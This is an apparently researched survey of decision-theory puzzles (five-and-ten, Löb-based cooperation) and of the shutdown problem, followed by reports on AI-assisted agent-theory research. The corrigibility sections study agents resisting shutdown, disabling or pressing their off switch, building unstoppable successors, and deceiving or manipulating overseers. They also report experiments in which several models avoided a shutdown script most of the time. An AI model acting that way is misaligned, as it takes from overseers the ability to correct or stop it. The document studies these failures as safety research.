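### How the agent talks itself into the five

Let $P$ be the sentence "if $A$ takes the five, the payoff is 5, and if $A$ takes the ten, the payoff is 0".

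1. Suppose $P$ is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of a sentence with $x>y$, because $P$ is such a sentence.
3. The agent therefore takes the five.
4. The world pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
5. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
6. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. These steps used only the code of the two programs, so the system can prove this too.
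7. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical error. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this statement spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* blames the agent's rule, which amounts to taking the five whenever it can prove that it will. A proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about each bill's payoff and take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because both true payoffs follow immediately from the world's code. But in a more complicated world, the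 genuine proofs get longer, while the spurious ones stay short because spurious proofs bypass the world's details.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Suppose an agent believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly, so it will always turn left. One could force the agent to try every action at random now and then, but a random action can have different results from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, an excellent judge of character, may not foresee a single random theft but would not hire a habitual thief.

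### Acting against any proof

Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev found a repair that prevents spurious proofs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent three instructions. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow whichever policy would have seemed best in advance.)

1. "Play chicken with the universe": if it is provable that you won't take some action, take that action immediately.
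2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system could prove "if $A$ takes the ten, the payoff is 0". It can also prove from the world's code that if $A$ takes the ten, the payoff is 10. Both can be true only if $A$ does not take the ten, so the system could prove that $A$ doesn't. $A$ would then take the ten by the first instruction, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such spurious proof exists, and $A$ takes the ten.

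To follow the first instruction, the agent has to know whether any proof exists, however long. No ordinary program can do this in general, so Slepnev gives the agent an imaginary oracle that answers such questions. Slepnev's main complaint about earlier attempts was that nobody could define precisely how "silly" counterfactuals, such as the spurious ones, differ from "serious" ones. The chicken rule makes the silly ones unprovable but still doesn't define the difference.

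Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, objects that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code, and the rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Searching for the best outcome first

The order of the search can have the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the current one. If the agent could prove that it won't take the ten, then anything would follow from "$A$ takes the ten", including the best outcome. The agent would then take the ten, so this order has the chicken rule built in.

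Benson-Tilsen proved that, in a simple model, an agent is guaranteed to choose the best action only if it first looks for proofs that each action yields the highest possible payoff. If it instead first looks for proofs that taking the five yields 5 and that taking the ten yields 0, it takes the five.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a more general theorem about modal decision theories, which are rules that choose actions according to which statements are provable. Best-first search does at least as well as any other such rule if the payoff provably depends only on the action and the agent's proof system is strong enough. If the agent can prove that a rival takes action $a$ and gets outcome $o$, it can also prove that it would get $o$ by taking $a$ itself. The search therefore stops at $o$ or a better outcome.

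The condition about payoffs is important. Suppose the ten-dollar bill turns into blank paper if it is provable that the agent won't take it. For an agent with the chicken rule, no such proof exists, so the bill is real. But the agent can prove, again by Löb's theorem, that it would take the ten only if the chicken rule made it do so, which would require a proof that it won't take the ten. It concludes that the ten would be worthless and takes the five. A commenter on Slepnev's post wrote that they had "no good story for even slightly 'unfair' problems".

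Best-first search also fails when we use it to judge another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, although High would give 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. We can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, so we can also prove "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3". A search that tries Medium before High will return Medium as the program's best option.

### Functional decision theory

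Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere that function operates.

Functional decision theory's advantage is clearest in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard account, treats the other program's move as fixed. If that program cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $2p$ and defecting earns $2p+1$, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But identical programs must make the same move, so each gets 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and functional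 decision theory recommends cooperating.

Applying this reasoning more widely requires knowing what else would be different if the function returned another output. An exact copy of the agent would change its move, but Soares and Fallenstein also ask about a program that resembles the agent but never refers to it, and an opponent who relies on an imperfect model of the agent. They consider drawing a graph with arrows from the agent's algorithm to everything it affects, but write that "it is not at all clear how these logical updates could be defined". Functional decision theory thus relies on logical counterfactuals without defining them.

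### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also lead to a good result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but adding a single comment to one copy ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cannot prove that a defector will cooperate.

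It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever. Let $X$ be "the first cooperates" and $Y$ "the second cooperates". By the definition of FairBot, $\Box Y\to X$ and $\Box X\to Y$. If "$X$ and $Y$" is provable, then each part is provable, so both are true:

$$\Box(X\land Y)\to(X\land Y).$$

By Löb's theorem, $X\land Y$ is provable, so both programs cooperate. Slepnev first proved this.

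FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so misses the chance to earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

- Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Arithmetic, with an added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

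We can work out the match between PrudentBot and CooperateBot level by level. At each level, "$S$ is provable" counts as true if $S$ was true at every earlier level. Level 0 has no earlier levels, so every such claim counts as true there.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true |
| (b) "0 = 1" is provable | true | false | false |
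| (c) Either (b) is true, or CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false |
| (d) Both (a) and (c) are provable, so PrudentBot cooperates | true | true | false |

The values stop changing at level 2, and the final value gives the real move, so PrudentBot defects. For two FairBots, "both cooperate" is true at level 0 and therefore at every later level. The same method gives the outcome of any match between modal agents, whose moves depend only on which statements about their opponents' moves are provable. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked its results.

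These agents can search proofs of any length, which a real computer cannot do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for limited searches. Let $\Box_n$ mean "provable in at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$. If the system proves

$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\quad\text{for all }k,$$

then for some threshold $\hat k$ it also proves $p(k)$ for all $k>\hat k$. The limit $f(k)$ has to grow fast enough, which for an efficient proof system means faster than $\log k$. It follows that two FairBots that search all proofs of up to $k$ characters cooperate once $k$ is large enough. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

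### What a theorem prover could do now

A theorem prover could start on much of this now. Critch's theorem and Benson-Tilsen's result have fixed statements that someone could write in Lean. For a particular proof system, a prover could also look for tighter bounds on the smallest $k$ at which two FairBots cooperate.

Other questions still need a definition. The first open problem Barasz and colleagues list is whether there is a "natural, nonvacuous, and nontrivial definition of optimality" for modal agents. A prover can help rule out candidate definitions. For example, no modal agent does best against every opponent, because for any two modal agents that ever behave differently, some third agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

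Someone could also propose a definition of logical counterfactual and use a prover to check whether an agent that uses it takes the ten. But taking the ten is only one test, and experts disagree about the right answers to others. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself. Work on logical induction, by contrast, started from a list of properties that researchers wanted. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a satisfactory general method for counterfactuals exists, or even that their own questions about which laws of logic would fail are meaningful.

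### Does anyone need the definition?

Perhaps there are no correct counterfactuals, and an agent invents whichever ones it finds useful. A designer can avoid counterfactuals by putting different programs into the same situation and comparing their payoffs. Each program's action is real, so nobody has to imagine a program violating logic. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could evaluate its own options this way if the payoff depends only on the action.

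Demski and Garrabrant reply that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because people do manage to take the ten, and we can't yet describe how. They use the example because it exposes a gap in our understanding of choice, even when the agent knows everything about its world. They don't expect future machines to take the five.

The designer's method is enough for the plain five-and-ten problem, but it is less helpful when an agent faces its own copy. If we replace only one of the two programs, defecting looks better, and if we replace both, cooperating does. To choose between these comparisons, we have to decide which parts of the world would change along with the agent's decision, and we were supposed to be able to use a definition of logical counterfactuals to decide that.

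## Corrigibility: agents that accept shutdown

Research on corrigibility, like the work that led to logical induction, began with a list of requirements. Researchers have not found an agent that provably meets all of them, and they now disagree about which requirements belong on the list.

The problem arises because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted an agent that tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds new systems. To get a problem small enough for mathematics, they studied a single shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which an agent seeking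 the highest expected score would meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### Making the agent indifferent

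Let $U_N$ be the agent's score for its normal goal and $U_S$ its score for shutting down properly. The simplest idea is to use $U_S$ if someone presses the button and $U_N$ if nobody does. Suppose normal work scores 10, a proper shutdown scores 4, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent expects 7 on average, so it will disable the button if it loses only 1 point by doing so, which leaves it with 9. If a shutdown scores 20 instead, the agent will press the button itself. Setting both scores to 10 works until the agent learns something that changes its prospects, for example that it has won a lottery.

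Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator, and asked how to make the AI indifferent rather than eager to seize the detonator. Soares and his co-authors adapted this idea to the button. If $a$ is the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, then

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N&\text{if nobody presses the button}\\U_S+f(a)&\text{if someone does,}\end{cases}$$

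$$f(a)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

In the example, the correction $f$ is $10-4=6$, so the agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Disabling the button would reduce that to 9, so the agent does not disable it. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then it can no longer change $f$ and can only improve $U_S$.

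The correction makes the agent's expected score equal to $\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$ for every action. The agent therefore behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes it to break the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and a working stop command would cost 1 in lost time:

| Software | Normal work | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Expected score |
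|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves out the stop command, however disastrous a failed shutdown would be, because the correction fully compensates it. For the same reason, it won't accept even a small loss to repair a broken button.

The agent may also press its own button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only on heads, so $\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press}]$ is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove this incentive, but the five-and-ten problem shows how hard it is to define counterfactuals.

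They consider the failure with successors harder to repair, because the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. Keeping successors obedient takes time and effort, and nobody has specified how much of its normal goal the agent should give up for this. Setting no limit would be a bad answer, since the agent might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. It is also unclear what counts as a proper shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping all its machines at once.

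### Deference from uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, changed the agent's goal instead of adding a correction. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

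Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for the person to decide is worth $0.6\times10=6$, because the person stops the action whenever it would be worth −10, and stopping it is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

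The assumption that the person is rational matters a great deal. If the person decides wrongly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6(1-q)-4q=6-10q$, which beats acting only if $q$ is below 40 percent. A robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good will wait only if the person errs less than 1 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors accept this consequence, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

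Later, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the person is boundedly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless the robot is uncertain about what the person wants. Even with that uncertainty, it may still disable the switch. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that even an agent that shares the person's goals may resist shutdown if it has private information.

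Soares and his co-authors had already objected to relying on the agent's uncertainty, because the programmers may have made a mistake in how it learns what people want. Suppose the programmers tell the agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question. But it would have no doubt about the instruction itself, so it might then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

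### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility, because it doesn't require the agent to repair the button or build obedient successors. Three theorems describe agents that fail:

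- **Preferences lead to interference.** Suppose an agent can lower the chance of a press, raise it, or leave the button alone, and its choice changes nothing else. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will try to cause one.
- **Useful agents have many such preferences.** The theorem assumes *complete* preferences, meaning that the agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent, so that any improvement to one breaks the tie. Take an agent that likes discovering facts and could discover from 0 to 5 of them in a short life or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6.
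- **Patient agents will pay to control the button.** If an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before the second step.

Any agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can look for a condition that an agent could violate and still be useful.

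Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, singles out the condition that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, if everything else is the same. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when told to. In the same way, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. After a request, the agent has a reason not to tamper with the button, because doing so would be disobedient. The request is also evidence that continuing to run would be harmful.

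Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy button, threaten people, or persuade them with misleading arguments. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually attractive opportunity to tamper. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly aligned agent can still stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys still won't eat its owner. They disagree about what training will produce, which the theorem can't settle.

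### Incomplete preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Someone may have no preference between two careers and still have none after one employer offers a slightly higher salary. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between any two courses of events of different lengths, and to have preferences only between courses of the same length. The proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

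Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and sees that people are about to shut it down. Resisting costs one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely:

| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer compares the averages and resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the choices separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both columns.

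The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference between lengths of time before shutdown won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley compares this to an ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Under the assumption, the agent never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, it has some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length and better for one. The theorem doesn't cover cases where resisting gets the agent something useful for its work, such as extra computers, that it couldn't get while allowing shutdown.

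In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards POST by lowering their reward when they repeatedly choose the same trajectory length. Thorstad reports that when collecting coins in small grid worlds, the trained agents chose almost randomly between lengths and did nearly as well as possible for each length they chose.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent can press a button to extend a game from two steps to five. A POST agent presses the button only about half the time, even if the longer game offers far more coins. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because you would have more money whether or not you were jailed, which ignores that paying keeps you out of jail. Thornley has answered a similar comparison by pointing out that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one of the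 two situations, and a POST agent has no such preference. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent still collects fewer coins for its user.

### Nayebi's ranked scores

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward it for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

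Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the agent's first score from +1 to −1, which lowers its weighted total by $2\times7=14$. The agent could gain at most $8+3+2=13$ from the scores for truth, irreversible effects and the task, and nothing from the score for the switch, so it always waits for approval. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, suitable weights guarantee this, along with truthfulness and a working switch, whatever the agent and the person know.

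A second theorem covers many decisions in a row and allows for small errors in the learned scores. It requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain from future rewards, and this is a severe restriction. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 1 and the scores at one step can total up to 20. The theorem's condition is then

$$1>\frac{2\times20\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

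where $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. This holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1/41. No choice of weights allows a $\gamma$ of 1/9 or more, because larger weights also increase the future rewards. The theorem therefore covers only extremely impatient agents, and Thornley's third theorem suggests that such agents are not very useful.

Nayebi meets the requirement about successors by stipulating that every new agent inherits the five scores exactly. If an attacker can rewrite an agent, no general method can determine whether it will ever misbehave. One could build an agent that misbehaves only when some other program halts, so a general method would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps. Test runs can estimate how often an agent misbehaves within those steps, but they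 can't distinguish a zero chance of misbehavior from an extremely small one.

Soares and his co-authors had criticized penalties for bad behaviour ten years earlier. They argued that if an agent would benefit from misleading its programmers but loses points for "deception", it will look for ways to mislead them that don't meet the definition of deception. They compared adding such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when the designer should fix the heating instead. Nayebi regards learning accurate scores as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but Soares and his co-authors think a system that searches for errors in its scores is badly designed even if it finds none.

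*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the three approaches in a game where the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. In a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for losing a higher-ranked one, so designers don't have to choose weights large enough to enforce that ranking.

### Where the definitions disagree

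Most of these disputes concern the definitions and assumptions rather than the proofs. The definitions give different answers in simple cases:

| Definition | Must a car let a toddler switch it off? | May a system get itself shut down if its plan is dangerous? | Must its successors obey shutdown commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Off-switch game | Not always | Yes, if that seems best for people | Not covered |
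| Thornley | Yes | No | Not required |
| Nayebi | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thorstad | Only to avert a catastrophe | Yes | Not covered |

The second column shows the sharpest disagreement. Soares and his co-authors forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown, because it might do something harmful to make people press the button. Thorstad drops this rule, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had become dangerous. The paper acknowledges that the agent could manipulate people into pressing the button but argues that this problem "is not so serious".

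Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An agent can always wait for approval and still do harm if the person approves bad plans, while another can do good without ever asking for approval. People who want both have to decide how much benefit they would give up for control. Physicists also faced a choice of axioms for Yang–Mills theory, but they could check candidates against calculations and experiments that everyone accepted. Corrigibility researchers rely on test cases, and they disagree about the right answers to some of them.

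### What would count as a solution

Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting those conditions will accept shutdown, and a way to train agents to meet them. Only the proof is a task for a theorem prover, which can't start until someone has chosen the conditions.

Researchers could also make useful progress without agreeing on a full definition, for example by proving an impossibility theorem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves one about a different conflict, between helping people and not helping attackers. Conitzer's slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, illustrate this conflict with two people who ask a chatbot how someone might make a coworker unhappy. One wants to do it and the other wants to be prepared for it. An assistant that gives everyone the same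 advice can't help the second person as much as possible without doing the same for the first. Its designers therefore have to give up some helpfulness, accept some harm, or let the assistant consider who is asking.

A similar theorem about shutdown could show that no agent can satisfy a precise version of the fourth and fifth requirements together. Designers would then know they had to weaken one. But the theorem would have to apply to a broad class of agents. Nayebi proved that no agent maximizing a single stream of rewards can meet all five requirements in every environment, but the proof uses environments where the agent can tamper with its rewards and where the reward function wrongly approves of catastrophes. A designer could reasonably respond by trying to remove those two faults.

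The other possibility is a partial guarantee with assumptions that engineers can check, and POST comes closest to this. It doesn't cover successors or broken buttons, but it requires that resisting shutdown always have some downside for the agent, which engineers can work on through security and monitoring. They would also have to test whether training had produced the intended preferences, since the theorem applies only to agents that have them.

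Even such tests depend on what counts as a request to shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to allow shutdown, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. In many of the original refusals, the models may therefore have put the assigned task first because nobody had clearly told them to stop.

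## What happened when researchers used AI on agent theory

There is little direct evidence on whether AI can help with agent theory. Most of it comes from informal reports by researchers who use language models in their own work, which can be out of date within months.

### Wentworth and Lorell's experience

John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents, a mathematical account of which summaries of the world different agents are likely to share. If one person sees a thousand tosses of a biased coin and another sees the next thousand, each can estimate the bias well. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. The bias is a natural latent because it has both properties, at least approximately.

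In March 2026 Wentworth answered a LessWrong question, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. He wrote that Lorell was trying to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they often wrote useful code. For anything novel they were "almost always useless in our experience", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

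Wentworth gave no examples, but some are easy to imagine for natural latents. A lookup could be a search for a standard inequality between two measures of how much probability distributions differ. A dense but simple proof could chain several such inequalities to show that a small error in the assumptions causes only a small error in the conclusion. The novel part was choosing the two properties that define a natural latent and seeing that they belong together.

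One attempt a day adds up to a couple of hundred in a working year, so this was more than a casual trial. But Wentworth didn't publish a record of the tasks, the models or the failures, so nobody else can work out a success rate. Two months before Wentworth wrote, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Erdős Problem 728 with a variation on published arguments, which fits Wentworth's description well. The unit-distance construction and the fast algorithms for 3-SAT came after Wentworth wrote.

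Someone later asked Wentworth and Lorell whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol models were any different. The questioner had noticed no significant difference, but admitted having become "really lazy about testing". One reply said that Anthropic's coding agent had dramatically sped up the pair's programming even before Fable, but that it had mediocre taste and they would not let it write research code unsupervised. Otherwise, according to the same reply, the models were still mostly a better search engine. Another reply said that it was too early to tell, that the new models were definitely better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and that both were still being tested.

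These comments probably refer to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which solved any of Thomas Bloom's 68 hard Erdős conjectures in August. If so, they are weak evidence about the models behind the October results. The remark about laziness suggests that, more generally, people who got poor results from older models may not bother to test each new one. A participant in the discussion opened a prediction market on the question, which gives people some reason to keep checking, though someone will still have to decide what counts as novel theory.

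### An agent that does not trust itself

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, posted on LessWrong on October 16, 2026, shows in more detail how one researcher used AI. The researcher wrote it during an extension of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. The post treats a single agent at different times as a series of players, called time slices. It is about how the agent can get stuck with a bad plan even though all its slices want the same thing.

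*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* had raised this question by March. In one example, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done overall if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe his future selves will work hard even if he rests for their sake, so he stays up late working every night.

A simple game has the same structure. Each day an agent chooses 0, 1 or 2 and receives that many points. Each day of delay reduces the value of a point by 10 percent. The agent plans to choose 1 every day, but if it ever chooses another number, it plans to choose 0 forever after.

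If the agent follows this plan, it gets

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10.$$

If a slice chooses 2 instead, it gets 2 points that day and nothing afterward, because the later slices carry out the punishment. No slice can gain by changing only its own choice. But an agent that always chose 2 would get 20 points.

The October post compares several tests that a plan might have to pass. They differ in how much of the plan may change at once, and in whether the plan must also make sense in situations that it never leads to:

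| Test | What may change | Situations considered | Does the plan pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slice Nash equilibrium | One day's choice | Those the plan leads to | Yes |
| Nash equilibrium | The whole plan | Those the plan leads to | No, because always choosing 2 gives 20 |
| Time-slice subgame-perfect equilibrium | One day's choice | All | No, because after a 2, choosing 2 again beats choosing 0 |
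| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | The whole plan | All | No, for the same reason |

The post's main theorem is that any plan that passes the third test also passes the fourth. Suppose a plan passes the third test, but some other plan would do better from a certain day on. Payoffs in the distant future count for very little, so we can undo all the other plan's changes after some late enough day and still have an improvement. Now the two plans differ on only finitely many days. After the last of these days, the agent follows the original plan, so by the third test, restoring the original choice on that day can't make things worse. We can repeat this for each earlier day until we are back at the original plan. The original plan therefore does at least as well as the plan that was supposed to beat it, which is a contradiction.

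Game theorists have long known this result as the one-shot deviation principle. The post says that its proof uses the same idea as published ones, and it omits the proof of one lemma as "morally obvious". The time-slice version of Nash equilibrium isn't new either, although the author complains that nobody seems to have found it interesting.

The author believes the definition of a "decision point" is original. A decision point is a set of possible histories in which an agent coordinates its choices for the benefit of only some of them. Under mutually assured destruction, for example, a country that has already been attacked makes things even worse for itself by retaliating, but its willingness to retaliate helps it in the history where the threat prevents the attack. The threat is credible only if the country coordinates its choices across both histories instead of deciding afresh in each.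 The author calls the definition tentative because it doesn't determine which groups of histories an agent can reasonably coordinate. Functional decision theory has a similar gap, since applying it requires knowing what else would change along with the agent's decision.

According to the post's disclosure, the author used Claude Opus 5.5 extensively to find and understand existing work and to draft some of the mathematics. The author wrote the prose without AI, and either wrote the mathematics or substantially reviewed and rewrote the model's drafts. The disclosure mentions no check besides this review, which is probably adequate for a standard theorem.

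Seven months after Wentworth's answer, a much newer model still did the literature search and helped with proofs of a familiar kind. A person had posed the central question before the AI-assisted post was written. This doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could not have proposed a good definition, because the author describes no attempt to get one from it.

### Formalizing a known theorem

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is a new nonprofit that wants to automate much of alignment research. Its staff come from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The founders argue that theory allows more automation because it offers better ways to tell which automated work is promising, and that one proof is worth many experiments.

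In October 2026 the organization announced that its agents had formalized resolution of singularities, the theorem that one can replace a shape defined by polynomial equations with a smooth shape that is the same almost everywhere. Singularities include places where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp point.

The curve

$$y^2=x^2(x+1)$$

crosses itself at $(0,0)$. Write $y=tx$, so that $t$ is the slope of the line from the crossing to a point on the curve. Dividing both sides by $x^2$ gives

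$$t^2=x+1,$$

which is a smooth parabola. The crossing has become two separate points, $t=1$ and $t=-1$, one for each branch of the curve.

Learning theorists care about this because training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, and the settings with the lowest loss often form a shape with singularities. Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss

$$L=(y^2-x^2-x^3)^2,$$

which is zero exactly on the curve above. With $y=tx$ and $s=t^2-1-x$, this becomes

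$$L=x^4s^2.$$

The loss is now a product of powers. We can calculate the area of settings near the crossing that have almost no loss from the exponents and from how the substitution changes areas. The area where $L<\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ near the crossing but like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ along a smooth stretch of the curve, so a larger area near the crossing has almost no loss. Singular learning theory uses such differences to explain which solutions a model tends to learn and how well they generalize. Resolution of singularities makes the same calculation possible for much more complicated losses.

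The theorem and its proof already existed. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Resolution of singularities* cites Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 paper, which covers number systems of characteristic zero, where repeatedly adding 1 never gives 0. These systems include the real numbers, which learning theory needs.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how people and agents divided the work. A researcher and several agents first wrote two plans, an outline for people to read and a 112-page document that split the proof into small steps and closely followed the published literature. The researcher then gave the plan to an orchestrator, an agent that starts and directs other agents. Some of these other agents worked out mathematics in ordinary notation, some wrote Lean, and some checked that the project was staying on track. Besides the plan, the agents needed little more than a set of skills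 drawn from the organization's earlier formalization projects.

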